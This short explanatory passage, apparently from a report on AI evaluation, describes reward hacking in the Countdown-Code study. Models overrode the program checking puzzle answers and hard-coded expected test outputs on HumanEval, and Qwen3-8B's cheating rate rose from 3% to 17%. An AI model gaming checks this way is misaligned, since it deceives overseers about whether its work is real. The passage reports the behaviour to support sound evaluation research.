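Agents need a separate test in new situations because an unwanted habit can take a different form there. The models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) learned to cheat on number puzzles by overriding the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, they instead wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. Qwen3-8B's cheating rate on HumanEval rose from 3% before reinforcement learning on the puzzles to 17% afterwards. A designer who penalised overriding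 the checker, and then counted only that form of cheating, could report complete success while the agent continued to write expected answers into its code.
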